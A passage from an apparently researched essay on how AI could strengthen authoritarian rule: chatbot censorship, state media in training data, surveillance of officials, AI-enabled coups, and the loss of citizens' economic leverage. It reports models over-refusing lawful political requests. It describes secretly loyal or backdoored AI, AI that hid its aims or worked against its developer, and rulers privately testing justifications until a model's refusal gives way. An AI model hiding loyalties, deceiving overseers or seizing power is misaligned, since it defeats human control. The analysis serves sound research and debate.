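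An authoritarian government can block opposing messages, so one-sided persuasion is more realistic there. But its citizens may distrust anything that appears to come from the state, and they can compare its claims about the economy with their own wages. It is probably easier to persuade someone to support an unfamiliar policy than to convince a newly unemployed person that the government is competent. No experiment has tested AI persuasion under those conditions, so the British results are not a sound estimate of how much support a dictator could gain.

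### What AI assistants tell people

A government could get people's attention more easily if it could influence the AI assistants they already use. Under Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a chatbot to the public, and its output must uphold "core socialist values". CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports that 611 generative AI services had completed mandatory registration by November 2025.

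In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the five American models less than 3 percent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

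The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot fully explain it. The Chinese model that refused least often was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu think regulation is an important cause but caution that their comparison cannot prove it.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models follow the same logic as the censors whom King and colleagues studied. They asked the models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the name of the government between requests. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of requests set in China and 24 percent of otherwise identical requests set in a foreign democracy. One of them, Kimi, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but recommended official channels instead when the city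 was Chinese.

The models were also especially likely to refuse to help people organise. They refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 24 percent of requests that only expressed support. This closely resembles the pattern King and colleagues found. But the models also refused 42 percent of requests to express criticism without organising anyone, which the older censors might well have allowed. In a separate test, three of the models correctly classified 95 percent of such criticism as not organising anyone, so they can generally distinguish criticism from organising even when they refuse.

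American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, though much less often than the Chinese models did. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found a similar pattern for other countries. The board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, asked ten leading models to write critical material such as protest flyers and poems. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* reports average refusal rates of 14 percent for countries with permissive speech laws and 34 percent for restrictive ones. Suzor, a board member, lists the restrictive countries in *An Export We Don't Want* as Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. He thinks the models somehow reflect those countries' restrictions. The models might instead refuse because their developers trained them to avoid helping with anything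 that could get a user into trouble, and refusal rates alone cannot show which explanation is right.

State media can influence foreign language models even when the government has no authority over the companies that build them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public dataset that developers use to train language models. They found that 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread elsewhere on the web.

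Waight and colleagues tested whether such text matters by giving Llama 2, an American model that anyone can download, additional training on scripted Chinese news. After training on 6,400 articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80 percent of the time. They also asked a commercial model, GPT-3.5, the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75 percent of comparisons. For questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese answer no more often than chance. Across 37 countries where one language is dominant, commercial models also tended to describe a government more favourably in the country's own language if its press was less free.

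The additional training shows that state media can change a model's answers, but commercial developers do not publish enough about their training data to show how much it affects their models. The audits are also from 2023 and 2024. Co-author Solomon Messing reports on his website that newer models complete memorised state-media phrases at substantially higher rates than the older ones. This shows the text is still in their training data, though a model can complete a slogan without supporting it in its other answers.

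Developers can remove some of this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filter Russian-language web text particularly strictly, because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state on subjects such as LGBT rights, and the surviving text makes the official view look like a consensus. But filtering cannot restore what people were afraid to write.

Company executives can shape a model's politics more directly than any foreign government. Waight and colleagues note that xAI, Elon Musk's company, acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic. Users noticed because the change was crude. They would probably find it harder to notice an assistant that slightly favoured its owner's allies, although in a competitive market they can compare it with others. Calvert (2026) reports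 in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July 2026 against companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. A government could use such a rule to protect users, or to punish companies whose chatbots criticise it.

### The dictator's information problem

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma". The more a ruler frightens people, the less he can judge his support from their professions of loyalty. Timur Kuran, another economist, argued that people's habit of hiding their real preferences helps explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

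In Kuran's explanation, people differ in how many others must protest before they will join in. Suppose that in a group of ten, one person will protest alone, two will join once two others are protesting, and the other seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. Only the first person protests. But if one of the people who needed two companions becomes a little angrier and needs only one, that person joins the first, which is enough for the next, and soon all ten are protesting. The day before, the ruler and the public would have seen only one protester.

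Monitoring might solve this problem, because people's private messages and movements reveal things they would never tell an official. It could also help a ruler check the reports of local officials who hide bad news. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) describes a related belief in policy circles that China is bound to lead in AI because it has over a billion citizens and little protection against surveillance.

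Farrell and colleagues expect AI to mislead autocrats. In a passage quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, they argue that AI can undermine autocratic regimes by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". The political scientist Eddie Yang has some evidence for part of this argument. His study of the digital dictator's dilemma found that censorship models were less accurate where there had been more repression. He used 10 million Weibo posts and, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. This is good evidence that fear and censorship can make a censor's software less accurate, but it does not show that inaccurate software has led a ruler into a bad decision.

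An invented city of a million people under a strict lockdown illustrates both arguments. At first, 600,000 people oppose the lockdown and 400,000 support it. All the supporters post their approval online, but only one opponent in six dares to complain. The mayor's AI system classifies every post correctly and reports what share are complaints.

| What the AI system reads | Complaints | Approving posts or messages | Opposition it reports | Real opposition |
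|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | 100,000 | 400,000 | 20% | 60% |
| Public posts after censors delete half the complaints | 50,000 | 400,000 | 11% | 60% |
| Private messages, where five in six opponents are honest | 500,000 | 400,000 | 56% | 60% |
| Censored public posts after arrests, when one opponent in twelve complains | 29,000 | 300,000 | 9% | 70% |

The system reads every post correctly, and collecting more of them would not help. The last row shows the spiral that Farrell and colleagues worry about. The mayor sees 11 percent opposition, keeps the lockdown and arrests some of the people who complain. Real opposition rises to 70 percent, but reported opposition falls to 9 percent because more people keep quiet, so the policy appears to be working.

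The private messages support the case for monitoring because they bring the estimate close to the truth, but only while people think nobody is reading them. This is why Xu expects rulers to keep most of their surveillance secret. A mayor could also use the messages only to measure opinion and never to punish anyone, although the police would be tempted to make arrests. Or he could look at evidence that doesn't depend on people's honesty, such as how many are trying to leave the city.

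A ruler who monitors citizens is therefore likely to learn a good deal about what they are doing, but less about what they would do if they stopped being afraid. In Kuran's example, the ruler would need to know how many others must be protesting before each person would join, and people may not know this about themselves until they face the choice.

A government can fill some gaps in its data with text from countries where people speak more freely. Yang and Margaret Roberts point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies is valuable for AI that authoritarian states use for repression. Foreign posts could help a model recognise a call to protest that Chinese users have learned not to write. They would be much less useful for estimating how many people in Henan are angry about their bank deposits.

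Even accurate information helps a ruler only if someone dares to pass it on and he is willing to act on it. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression reduces the immediate danger to a dictator but makes the consequences of losing power worse for him. He then chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and becomes more likely to make a serious mistake. Better monitoring would not fix this, and might make it worse if he used it mainly to test his advisers' loyalty.

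The selective censorship that King and colleagues found was a reasonable compromise for a ruler because it removed calls to gather but left many complaints for officials to read. Liu and colleagues argue that rulers lose this useful information when chatbots refuse to help with ordinary criticism. That may be true of complaints that people then never publish, but someone who asks a chatbot to help write a complaint has already described the problem to the company that runs it. A government with access to the company's records could learn from the request even if the chatbot refused.

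## Officials and soldiers who can be watched or replaced

Even a ruler who knows what the public thinks can lose power to the people who work for him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Among the 303 whose manner of removal he could establish, regime insiders removed more than six times as many as popular uprisings did.

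| What ended the leader's rule | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any removal by an insider a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. The 205 therefore include Nikita Khrushchev, whom Leonid Brezhnev replaced in 1964, and Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah, whom military officers ousted in 1966. The count leaves out leaders who died naturally, lost an election or handed power to an heir.

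The categories overlap, because soldiers can also decide the outcome of an uprising. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in December 1989 after a rally of about 100,000 people turned against him and protests spread across the country, but he lost control only when the army refused to keep using force.

Most authoritarian leaders cannot govern alone, so they share power with generals, party officials and other allies. Those allies can stop the leader from taking more than his share only by threatening to remove him, an arrangement that Svolik calls contested autocracy. Occasionally a leader such as Stalin becomes an "established" autocrat, with so much power that the threat is no longer credible. This is rare because he has to get away with several power grabs in a row. It can happen because his allies are never sure that a rebellion would succeed and may let each grab pass.

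AI might make established autocracy more common if it let a leader watch his allies closely while they learned little about him. In Svolik's account, regular meetings of a politburo or ruling council make it less common, because members can see whether the leader is keeping his bargain with them.

### Why a coup is a coordination problem

Generals who hate their leader still need to know what the other generals will do. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied this problem using data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to a review in Lawfare, he compares three models of a coup. A coup could be like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election, in which officers back the side they prefer. Singh favours the third model, a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose.

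Suppose a colonel prefers the president but cares most about being on the winning side. If he thinks the plotters have an 80 percent chance of success, he joins them, and so do other colonels who reason the same way. If they all think the chance is 20 percent, they stay loyal and the coup fails. The same officers with the same political opinions can therefore produce either result. Orbach (2017), who reviewed the book, compares this to winning over a hesitant politician by convincing him that everyone else has already decided.

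Plotters often try to seize the broadcasting station for this reason. An announcement that the government has fallen may be false, but every officer who hears it knows the others have heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh draws on Michael Chwe's work on it.

Expectations do not explain everything, because some people will refuse to join a coup even if it looks likely to succeed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that one of the coup attempts Singh uses as an example failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters.

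But coordination does help explain why very small forces sometimes win. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites Erica De Bruin's research on two such cases. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Neither group had to defeat the rest of the army as long as it stayed out of the way.

Rulers can make it harder for plotters to coordinate by dividing their forces. Iran, for example, keeps its Revolutionary Guard separate from the regular army. A plotter in one force has to guess what the other will do, and has little chance to find out if officers from the two rarely work together. But forces that distrust one another may fight badly in a war, and army officers may resent a favoured guard enough to turn against the ruler.

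Someone who controlled enough armed machines could avoid the coordination problem, because the machines would obey regardless of which side seemed to be winning. AI could also help plotters exploit the problem in a human army. In one of Davidson and colleagues' fictional scenarios, most of the military relies on the same AI adviser, and a group of officers hacks it to tell everyone that their coup already has broad support. The hacked adviser serves the same purpose as a captured broadcasting station, but each officer hears the announcement from a source he trusts.

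### Watching officials

Capable subordinates are dangerous to a dictator, because a general who can win a war can also lead a coup. Many dictators therefore appoint loyal mediocrities and put up with bad government. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, an essay that builds on a *Foreign Affairs* article co-written with Bruce Schneier, describes how AI could free dictators from this trade-off by letting them watch their subordinates more closely or replace them with machines.

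Elected leaders who want to escape the limits on their office also depend on subordinates to carry out their orders. A civil servant who thinks an order is abusive can work slowly, leak it or refuse to cooperate. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, calls civil servants a neglected source of democratic resilience. They can resist because politicians cannot perfectly observe what they think or do. But governments are collecting more data on their own staff, and AI can merge and analyse records that were once kept in separate systems. Nagawa argues that illiberal leaders can now find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal, and that the laws protecting civil servants need updating.

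Merging records matters because each one may prove little on its own. Forty people might have opened a leaked document, and hundreds might have been in the building that evening. If only one person in both groups also phoned a journalist, the investigator has a suspect within minutes.

A leader looking for disloyal officials would also get a much smaller share of false alarms than one looking for protest organisers. With 1,000 organisers among 10 million people, a system that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else was wrong about 99 percent of the people it flagged. Suppose instead that 500 of the 10,000 officials in a ministry are quietly obstructing the government. The same system would flag 450 of them and 95 others, so 83 percent of its flags would be right.

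Real error rates would probably be higher, because an official who delays an order on principle looks much like one who is careful or overworked. If the system wrongly flagged 10 percent of loyal officials, about two-thirds of those flagged would be loyal. A leader might accept these errors, since dismissing an official takes less effort than imprisoning a citizen, and the dismissals would frighten everyone who kept their job. But the ministry would also lose a tenth of its loyal staff.

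China has tried a similar method against corruption. According to the *Henchmen* essay, a system called Zero Trust compared records from over 150 government databases and linked 8,700 officials to embezzlement or favours for relatives. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019, under pressure from the officials it monitored.

The case supports Nagawa's claim that merged records can expose what officials hide, although embezzlement leaves records of payments and property that disloyalty may not. It also shows that monitoring has limits while a government still needs its staff, since officials who were hard to replace as a group weakened a system that could have caught many of them individually.

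The independence that lets a civil servant resist an abusive order also lets her take bribes or obstruct an elected government whose lawful policies she dislikes. Closer monitoring could reduce both bribery and obstruction. The danger Nagawa describes therefore depends on who sees the results and whether an accused official can appeal to someone the leader does not control.

### Replacing officials

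An official under constant watch can still refuse an order, but software doing the same job might not, and some people close to authoritarian governments see this as an advantage. The *Henchmen* essay quotes Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, who said that some of its news anchors do not exist and need no salary or insurance. Such anchors will also never walk onto a live news broadcast with an anti-war sign, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in Russia.

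Some governments have announced much larger ambitions. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. Neither statement is evidence that the software can do the work.

Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* reports that the US General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, plans to automate a million hours of work a year. The agency had already cut nearly 40 percent of its staff since October 2024. At about 1,800 hours per employee per year, a million hours is the work of roughly 550 people, so the agency would still need many employees.

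Even modest automation can remove officials who used their judgement. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* warns that automated decisions about benefits and penalties can mishandle unusual cases and make it unclear who is responsible. An official can listen to someone whose circumstances do not fit the form and explain the decision afterwards, but that person may have nobody to argue with if software makes the decision.

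Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider what would happen if artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, took over this kind of judgement throughout government. They use Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which freedom survives only while the state and society balance each other. AI could tip that balance towards the state by strengthening its surveillance and control, or towards society if companies and other groups with powerful AI made the state look weak and undermined its legitimacy.

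Replacing officials with software does not have to remove the check they provide. Software that reliably followed the law might reject an illegal order that a frightened clerk would have processed. This would depend largely on who wrote the software's instructions, and would be more likely if courts and legislators could inspect them.

### How AI could enable a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine the extreme case, in which AI replaces enough people for one person or a small group to seize control of a country. They assume AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and robots that can do soldiers' work. In April 2025 they wrote that these capabilities were far beyond existing systems but could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, as many researchers and company leaders believed. They also cited a 2023 survey of AI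 researchers whose median estimates ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition.

They estimate how much labour such AI could supply by dividing a company's computing power by that of a human brain. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips to perform 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain, the company could run between one million (10²³ / 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ / 10¹³) copies of a human-level worker. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation the brain performs. Even the low figure would give one company's leaders a very large workforce.

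One of the three risk factors Davidson and colleagues identify is AI that is openly loyal to an office-holder. A president could reasonably argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief. If the developers trained the robots to follow both the law and the president but never settled which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order. A war or other emergency would make it easier to deploy them before anyone had resolved the question.

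An AI system might also appear to serve the army or government that uses it while secretly serving someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this, particularly if AI had replaced the employees who might have noticed. Because AI systems would help to build their successors, the hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach military systems. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 Davidson and colleagues described the deception as basic and easy to discover.

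The remaining factor is exclusive access to AI much more powerful than anyone else's. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone will produce three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If so, a company four months ahead of its rivals would have a lead comparable to the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Executives could also narrow access inside the company by restricting its most dangerous systems to a few people and exempting themselves.

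A fictional narrative combines the three. In 2030 the US government merges all frontier AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, led by the scientist Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. As the systems approach superintelligence, he begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse them, and his private AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation has AI good enough to detect this, so the military adopts the systems in its drones, tanks and communications. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

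Reeves does not set out to become a dictator. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible kind of case is one like this, in which someone seeks a moderate amount of power and later decides that holding back would be worse. They don't say how many people would act this way.

The story depends heavily on its opening decision to create a single national project, which removes the competitors who could have inspected Reeves's systems and makes the military reliant on one supplier. The story also ends on the day of the coup, leaving open how Reeves would govern 50 states and how other nuclear powers would respond to an unelected scientist who controlled American weapons.

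Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. The table's last column adds an obvious obstacle to each.

| Route | What it requires | Who could attempt it | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Autonomous forces that put one leader's orders above the law | Head of state or senior commander | Officers and legislators can see the command rules in advance |
| Hidden loyalty | Autonomous forces that secretly serve an outsider | Head of an AI company or project | Auditors may have AI good enough to find the loyalty |
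| Hacking | Autonomous forces with shared weaknesses, and far better hacking AI than the defenders have | Anyone with exclusive access to that AI | Forces that use different systems are harder to seize together |
| Secret build-up | AI that can design and manufacture weapons with almost no human workers | Head of state, commander or company head | Factories, materials and electricity use are hard to hide |

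Only the secret build-up could work in a country whose army had not automated. Davidson and colleagues also argue that AI could help with conventional coups and with the gradual removal of limits on an elected leader, neither of which requires military robots. They propose safeguards, such as buying military AI from several suppliers.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, shows how power could become just as concentrated without a coup. In its "slowdown" ending, the leading American developer finds that its most advanced AI has been working against it, and replaces that AI with systems that people can control. A small committee of company leaders and government officials directs these systems, which soon become far more capable than any human. The AI Futures Project said that it did not endorse many of the actions in this ending, and that the ending relied on optimistic assumptions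 about how easily researchers could make AI safe.

A committee is safer than a single ruler as long as its members can stop one another. In Svolik's terms it resembles contested autocracy, and it shares the weakness that no outside authority can enforce the members' agreement. The arrangement might last if the AI systems accepted orders only from the committee as a whole, but if one member found a way to command them on his own, the others would have very little to threaten him with.

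### Could a ruler rely on automated forces?

Drones need spare parts, electricity and software updates, and the people who provide these could stop. Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem partly by assuming robots that can also do manual work. They cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, a figure that could fall below $1 with mass production. They also argue that a coup may need only a fraction of a country's forces.

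Drones would help a ruler more in taking power than in keeping it. A few hundred with full batteries might secure a capital for a day, but keeping them running for years would require a working supply chain and replacement chips, and most advanced chips come from a single manufacturer in Taiwan. Until robots can run most of an economy, the ruler will still depend on workers and foreign suppliers, though perhaps on fewer of them.

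If AI progress stays gradual, a ruler's generals and competitors will probably have AI nearly as good as his. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the number of groups training near-frontier models rose from four in the two decades before 2020 to more than twenty afterwards. The computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling about threefold each year, so poorer groups could often catch up with the frontier within a year or two. They still expect power to concentrate, because frontier costs were growing 2.5-fold a year and a lag of even a few months could be decisive once AI speeds up its own development.

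A ruler also has to trust the systems and whoever built them. Hidden loyalties in AI, usually discussed as a threat to democracies, should worry dictators just as much. If even expert auditors cannot find a secret loyalty, a president who replaces his human guards with a company's robots cannot know whether they will protect him. Davidson and colleagues accept that a ruler would need to find out which systems would support a coup, and suggest that he could ask his own AI advisers. But those advisers might share the same hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues also note that AI with goals of its own might help him take power and later take it from him.

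The *Henchmen* essay makes the more practical objection that AI systems will need engineers and data scientists for the foreseeable future. This small staff could be more dangerous to a ruler than a large army. Hundreds of officers need some public signal before they can act together, whereas five engineers who control the system could agree in private. The ruler could watch five people much more closely than five hundred, but he would need someone else to check that the engineers had not altered the monitoring system.

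AI might also refuse an unlawful order. Suppose such an order needs ten commanders to obey, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If machines that always obey replace eight of the commanders, that chance rises to 0.8², or 64 percent. If the eight machines instead all run on a single AI model that has a 50 percent chance of refusing, it falls to 32 percent.

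These numbers make a model's refusal look more reliable than it is, because a ruler may be able to test the model in advance. Asking a colonel whether he would join a coup risks exposure, but a ruler with a copy of the model could try different justifications in private until one worked. Every unit running that model would probably accept the same justification. Davidson and colleagues expect leaders to use AI to find such justifications. They add that AI systems usually know less than people about what is happening around them, so a ruler could deceive them with false information about an emergency.

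They also see a practical obstacle to building AI that can refuse orders. Militaries design their current systems to follow instructions and leave legal judgements to human operators, and commanders may not want a machine that can overrule them. Engineers could make a system more likely to refuse, but it would then sometimes refuse lawful orders in battle. A military that feared losing a war might not accept that risk.

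### How far armed forces have automated

By late 2026, no country had publicly fielded an autonomous force that could seize and hold a capital without people, but the American military had automated parts of targeting. According to Savage Minds, its Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and dozens of other sources, identifies possible targets and suggests how to strike them. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that the number of targets produced rose from fewer than 100 a day before Maven to more than 5,000 a day during the 2026 war with Iran. A few operators can now do work that took thousands of people two decades ago.

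Maven reduces the number of people who could object and the time they have to do it, though it is not fully autonomous. If ten people at a time reviewed 5,000 targets over 24 hours, each would have just under three minutes per target. This is a serious concern in a foreign war, but it is weaker evidence about coups, because choosing targets for an air strike is very different from controlling a city whose residents resist.

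The Pentagon has requested $54 billion in its 2027 budget for autonomous and remotely operated systems. A remotely operated drone still has a human pilot who can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a large drone budget doesn't show how close a military is to doing without soldiers.

Companies have also tried to limit how armed forces use their AI. Talking Points Memo's *Anthropic's Fight With the Pentagon Shows How AI Could Threaten a Crucial Safeguard of Democracy* recounts how the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful purposes", and in February 2026 it threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would have required every defence contractor to cut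 ties with the company. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 26 March a federal judge blocked the supply-chain designation while the case continued.

A supplier can therefore refuse, as an officer can, and a court can protect it from punishment. But the government can then look for another supplier, and a company's limits do little to protect the public if a competitor will do the work without them. The dispute also shows how much power a supplier might have over a ruler who had replaced his soldiers and had nobody else to turn to.

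## When the state depends less on citizens' work and taxes

A government that needs fewer officials and soldiers still has to pay for the ones it keeps, and for computers and weapons. Most governments raise this money largely by taxing people who work, so they lose revenue when people are too sick, badly educated or angry to work well. Workers can also bring an economy to a halt by going on strike. If AI did most of the work, a strike would stop very little, and much of the state's revenue would come from the companies that own the AI. Leaders would then lose much less by neglecting the public.

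### Two accounts of how people lose their leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting, striking and boycotting companies. They also have influence without trying, because states need taxpayers and recruits, and companies need workers and customers. People rarely notice this unintended influence because no modern economy has run without it.

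Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Relying on citizens can also eventually undermine an autocracy. Authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped bring about democracy two generations later.

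In their account, competition drives people out of the economy. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets faster AI systems decide. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social contributions for human workers but face few such costs for AI. As people come to expect automation, they invest less in the skills that AI may replace, which makes them easier to replace. Governments face similar pressure from rival states.

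No one has to intend this outcome, and Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could end up with AI systems instead of a human elite. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while losing influence over the economy and the state, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

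*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives human decision-makers a larger role. It argues that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people produce taxes or profits and can threaten leaders' hold on power. Once AI produces the income, spending on schools and welfare no longer earns a return, and Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. Some people reply that parents will always want human teachers, but the paper answers that this demand will not help if nobody has a reason to fund the schools.

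Drago and Laine expect companies to replace staff with AI, starting with the most junior. A firm that can use an AI system to do a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year might first hire fewer graduates. As the systems improve, it lays off junior staff, then managers, and perhaps finally its executives, though Drago and Laine call that last stage speculative. Regulation, trade unions and high costs could all slow the process.

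The two accounts differ on how much the outcome depends on leaders' choices. In Drago and Laine's account, leaders decide to stop investing in people, even if they never set out to make the public powerless. Voters could therefore identify the leaders responsible and try to remove them. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, replacing a leader would achieve less, because the successor would face the same competitors. Neither paper estimates how likely its outcome is. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a similar concentration of the world economy but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very serious consequences.

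### Who would pay for the state

A calculation with invented numbers shows how automation could change a government's finances. At first, the economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners. The government collects 35 percent of wages, including what workers pay in sales taxes, and 10 percent of profits. Automation then doubles output but cuts total wages to 40.

| Situation | Wages | Profits | Tax from wages | Tax from profits | Total revenue | Share of revenue from wages |
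|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 40 | 21 | 4 | 25 | 84% |
| After automation, same tax rates | 40 | 160 | 14 | 16 | 30 | 47% |
| After automation, profit tax doubled to 20% | 40 | 160 | 14 | 32 | 46 | 30% |

Workers' income after tax falls from 39 to 26, a loss of 13. At the old tax rates the government gains only 5, too little to compensate them. If it doubles the profit tax, it gains 21, enough to compensate every worker fully and have 8 left over. The outcome therefore depends on whether the government is willing to tax the owners, who now have far more money to spend on resisting.

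Drago and Laine doubt that governments would tax AI companies to pay everyone an income, partly because a country that did so might fall behind one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues point to a problem that would arise even if the government did pay. People who once supported the state with their taxes would depend on it for their income, which would give the state economic leverage over them. A government could threaten to stop the payments to a troublesome town far more easily than it could do without the town's taxes today.

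### Apex AI and Project Fortress

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, describes how this dependence might develop in *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Her fictional story begins in 2029, when an American company, Apex AI, builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its rivals, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government fears losing to China, so it places all American AI development under Project Fortress, which is controlled by a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

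By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the main decisions about military AI and the redistribution of income. The president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and Paradox AI that would give the combined company 60 percent of the computing power used for American AI. The council's systems produce economic models predicting that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Those systems all run on Apex technology and subtly favour the company, but nobody outside has AI good enough to detect this.

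By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. Executives from Apex and Paradox could seize control of the council openly, but they do not need to, because their systems draft most proposals and filter the information other members receive.

The last column of the table adds checks that could plausibly have worked at each step.

| Year | Step | How money or technology becomes political influence | Check that could still act |
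|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The government creates Project Fortress | Apex uses its technical lead to gain seats and supply the council's systems | Congress could refuse to fund a secret council or bar suppliers from sitting on it |
| 2032 | AI companies generate most federal tax revenue | The government fears harming the companies that fund it | Congress can change taxes, and unemployed voters can replace its members |
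| 2032 | The president tries to block the merger | Apex's systems produce the forecasts that defeat him | Regulators and courts could act on independent forecasts |
| 2035 | Company systems shape most major decisions | Executives control what other council members learn | Council members could form a majority against Apex, if they could find reliable information |

Apex's early influence comes more from its technical position than its wealth. The company sits on the council and supplies its advisers three years before AI firms pay most of the taxes. Tax revenue alone might not have defeated the president. A government that depends on AI companies has a reason not to harm them, but also a reason to prefer two competing taxpayers to one giant that can make demands. The biased forecasts and the decision to put all AI development into one secret project therefore matter a great deal to the story.

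The scenario also requires very fast growth, about 20 percent a year for the economy to triple between 2029 and 2035. At that rate, a country that started with a quarter of the world economy would have half of it by 2035 if all other economies stagnated. Slower growth would give legislators, courts and foreign governments more time to react.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a scenario in which a few people gain power without forming a secret council. Americans still vote, but parties choose their candidates with help from AI systems run by technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the most generous benefits. The public grows richer and has little reason to complain, while a few people decide foreign policy and investment.

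### What oil wealth does to governments

Rentier states already get most of their income from sources that require little work from their citizens. Political Violence at Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) sums up rentier state theory as "no taxation, no representation". A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in how he spends it.

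Political scientists disagree about how strong this political "resource curse" is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the earlier evidence in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They pointed out that countries with oil may differ from others in lasting ways that also affect their politics. For example, a country with weak institutions might fail to develop other industries, which could make oil look like the cause of its problems. So they studied how each country changed as its resource wealth changed, using data going back to 1800. They found no systematic tendency for resources to make countries less democratic.

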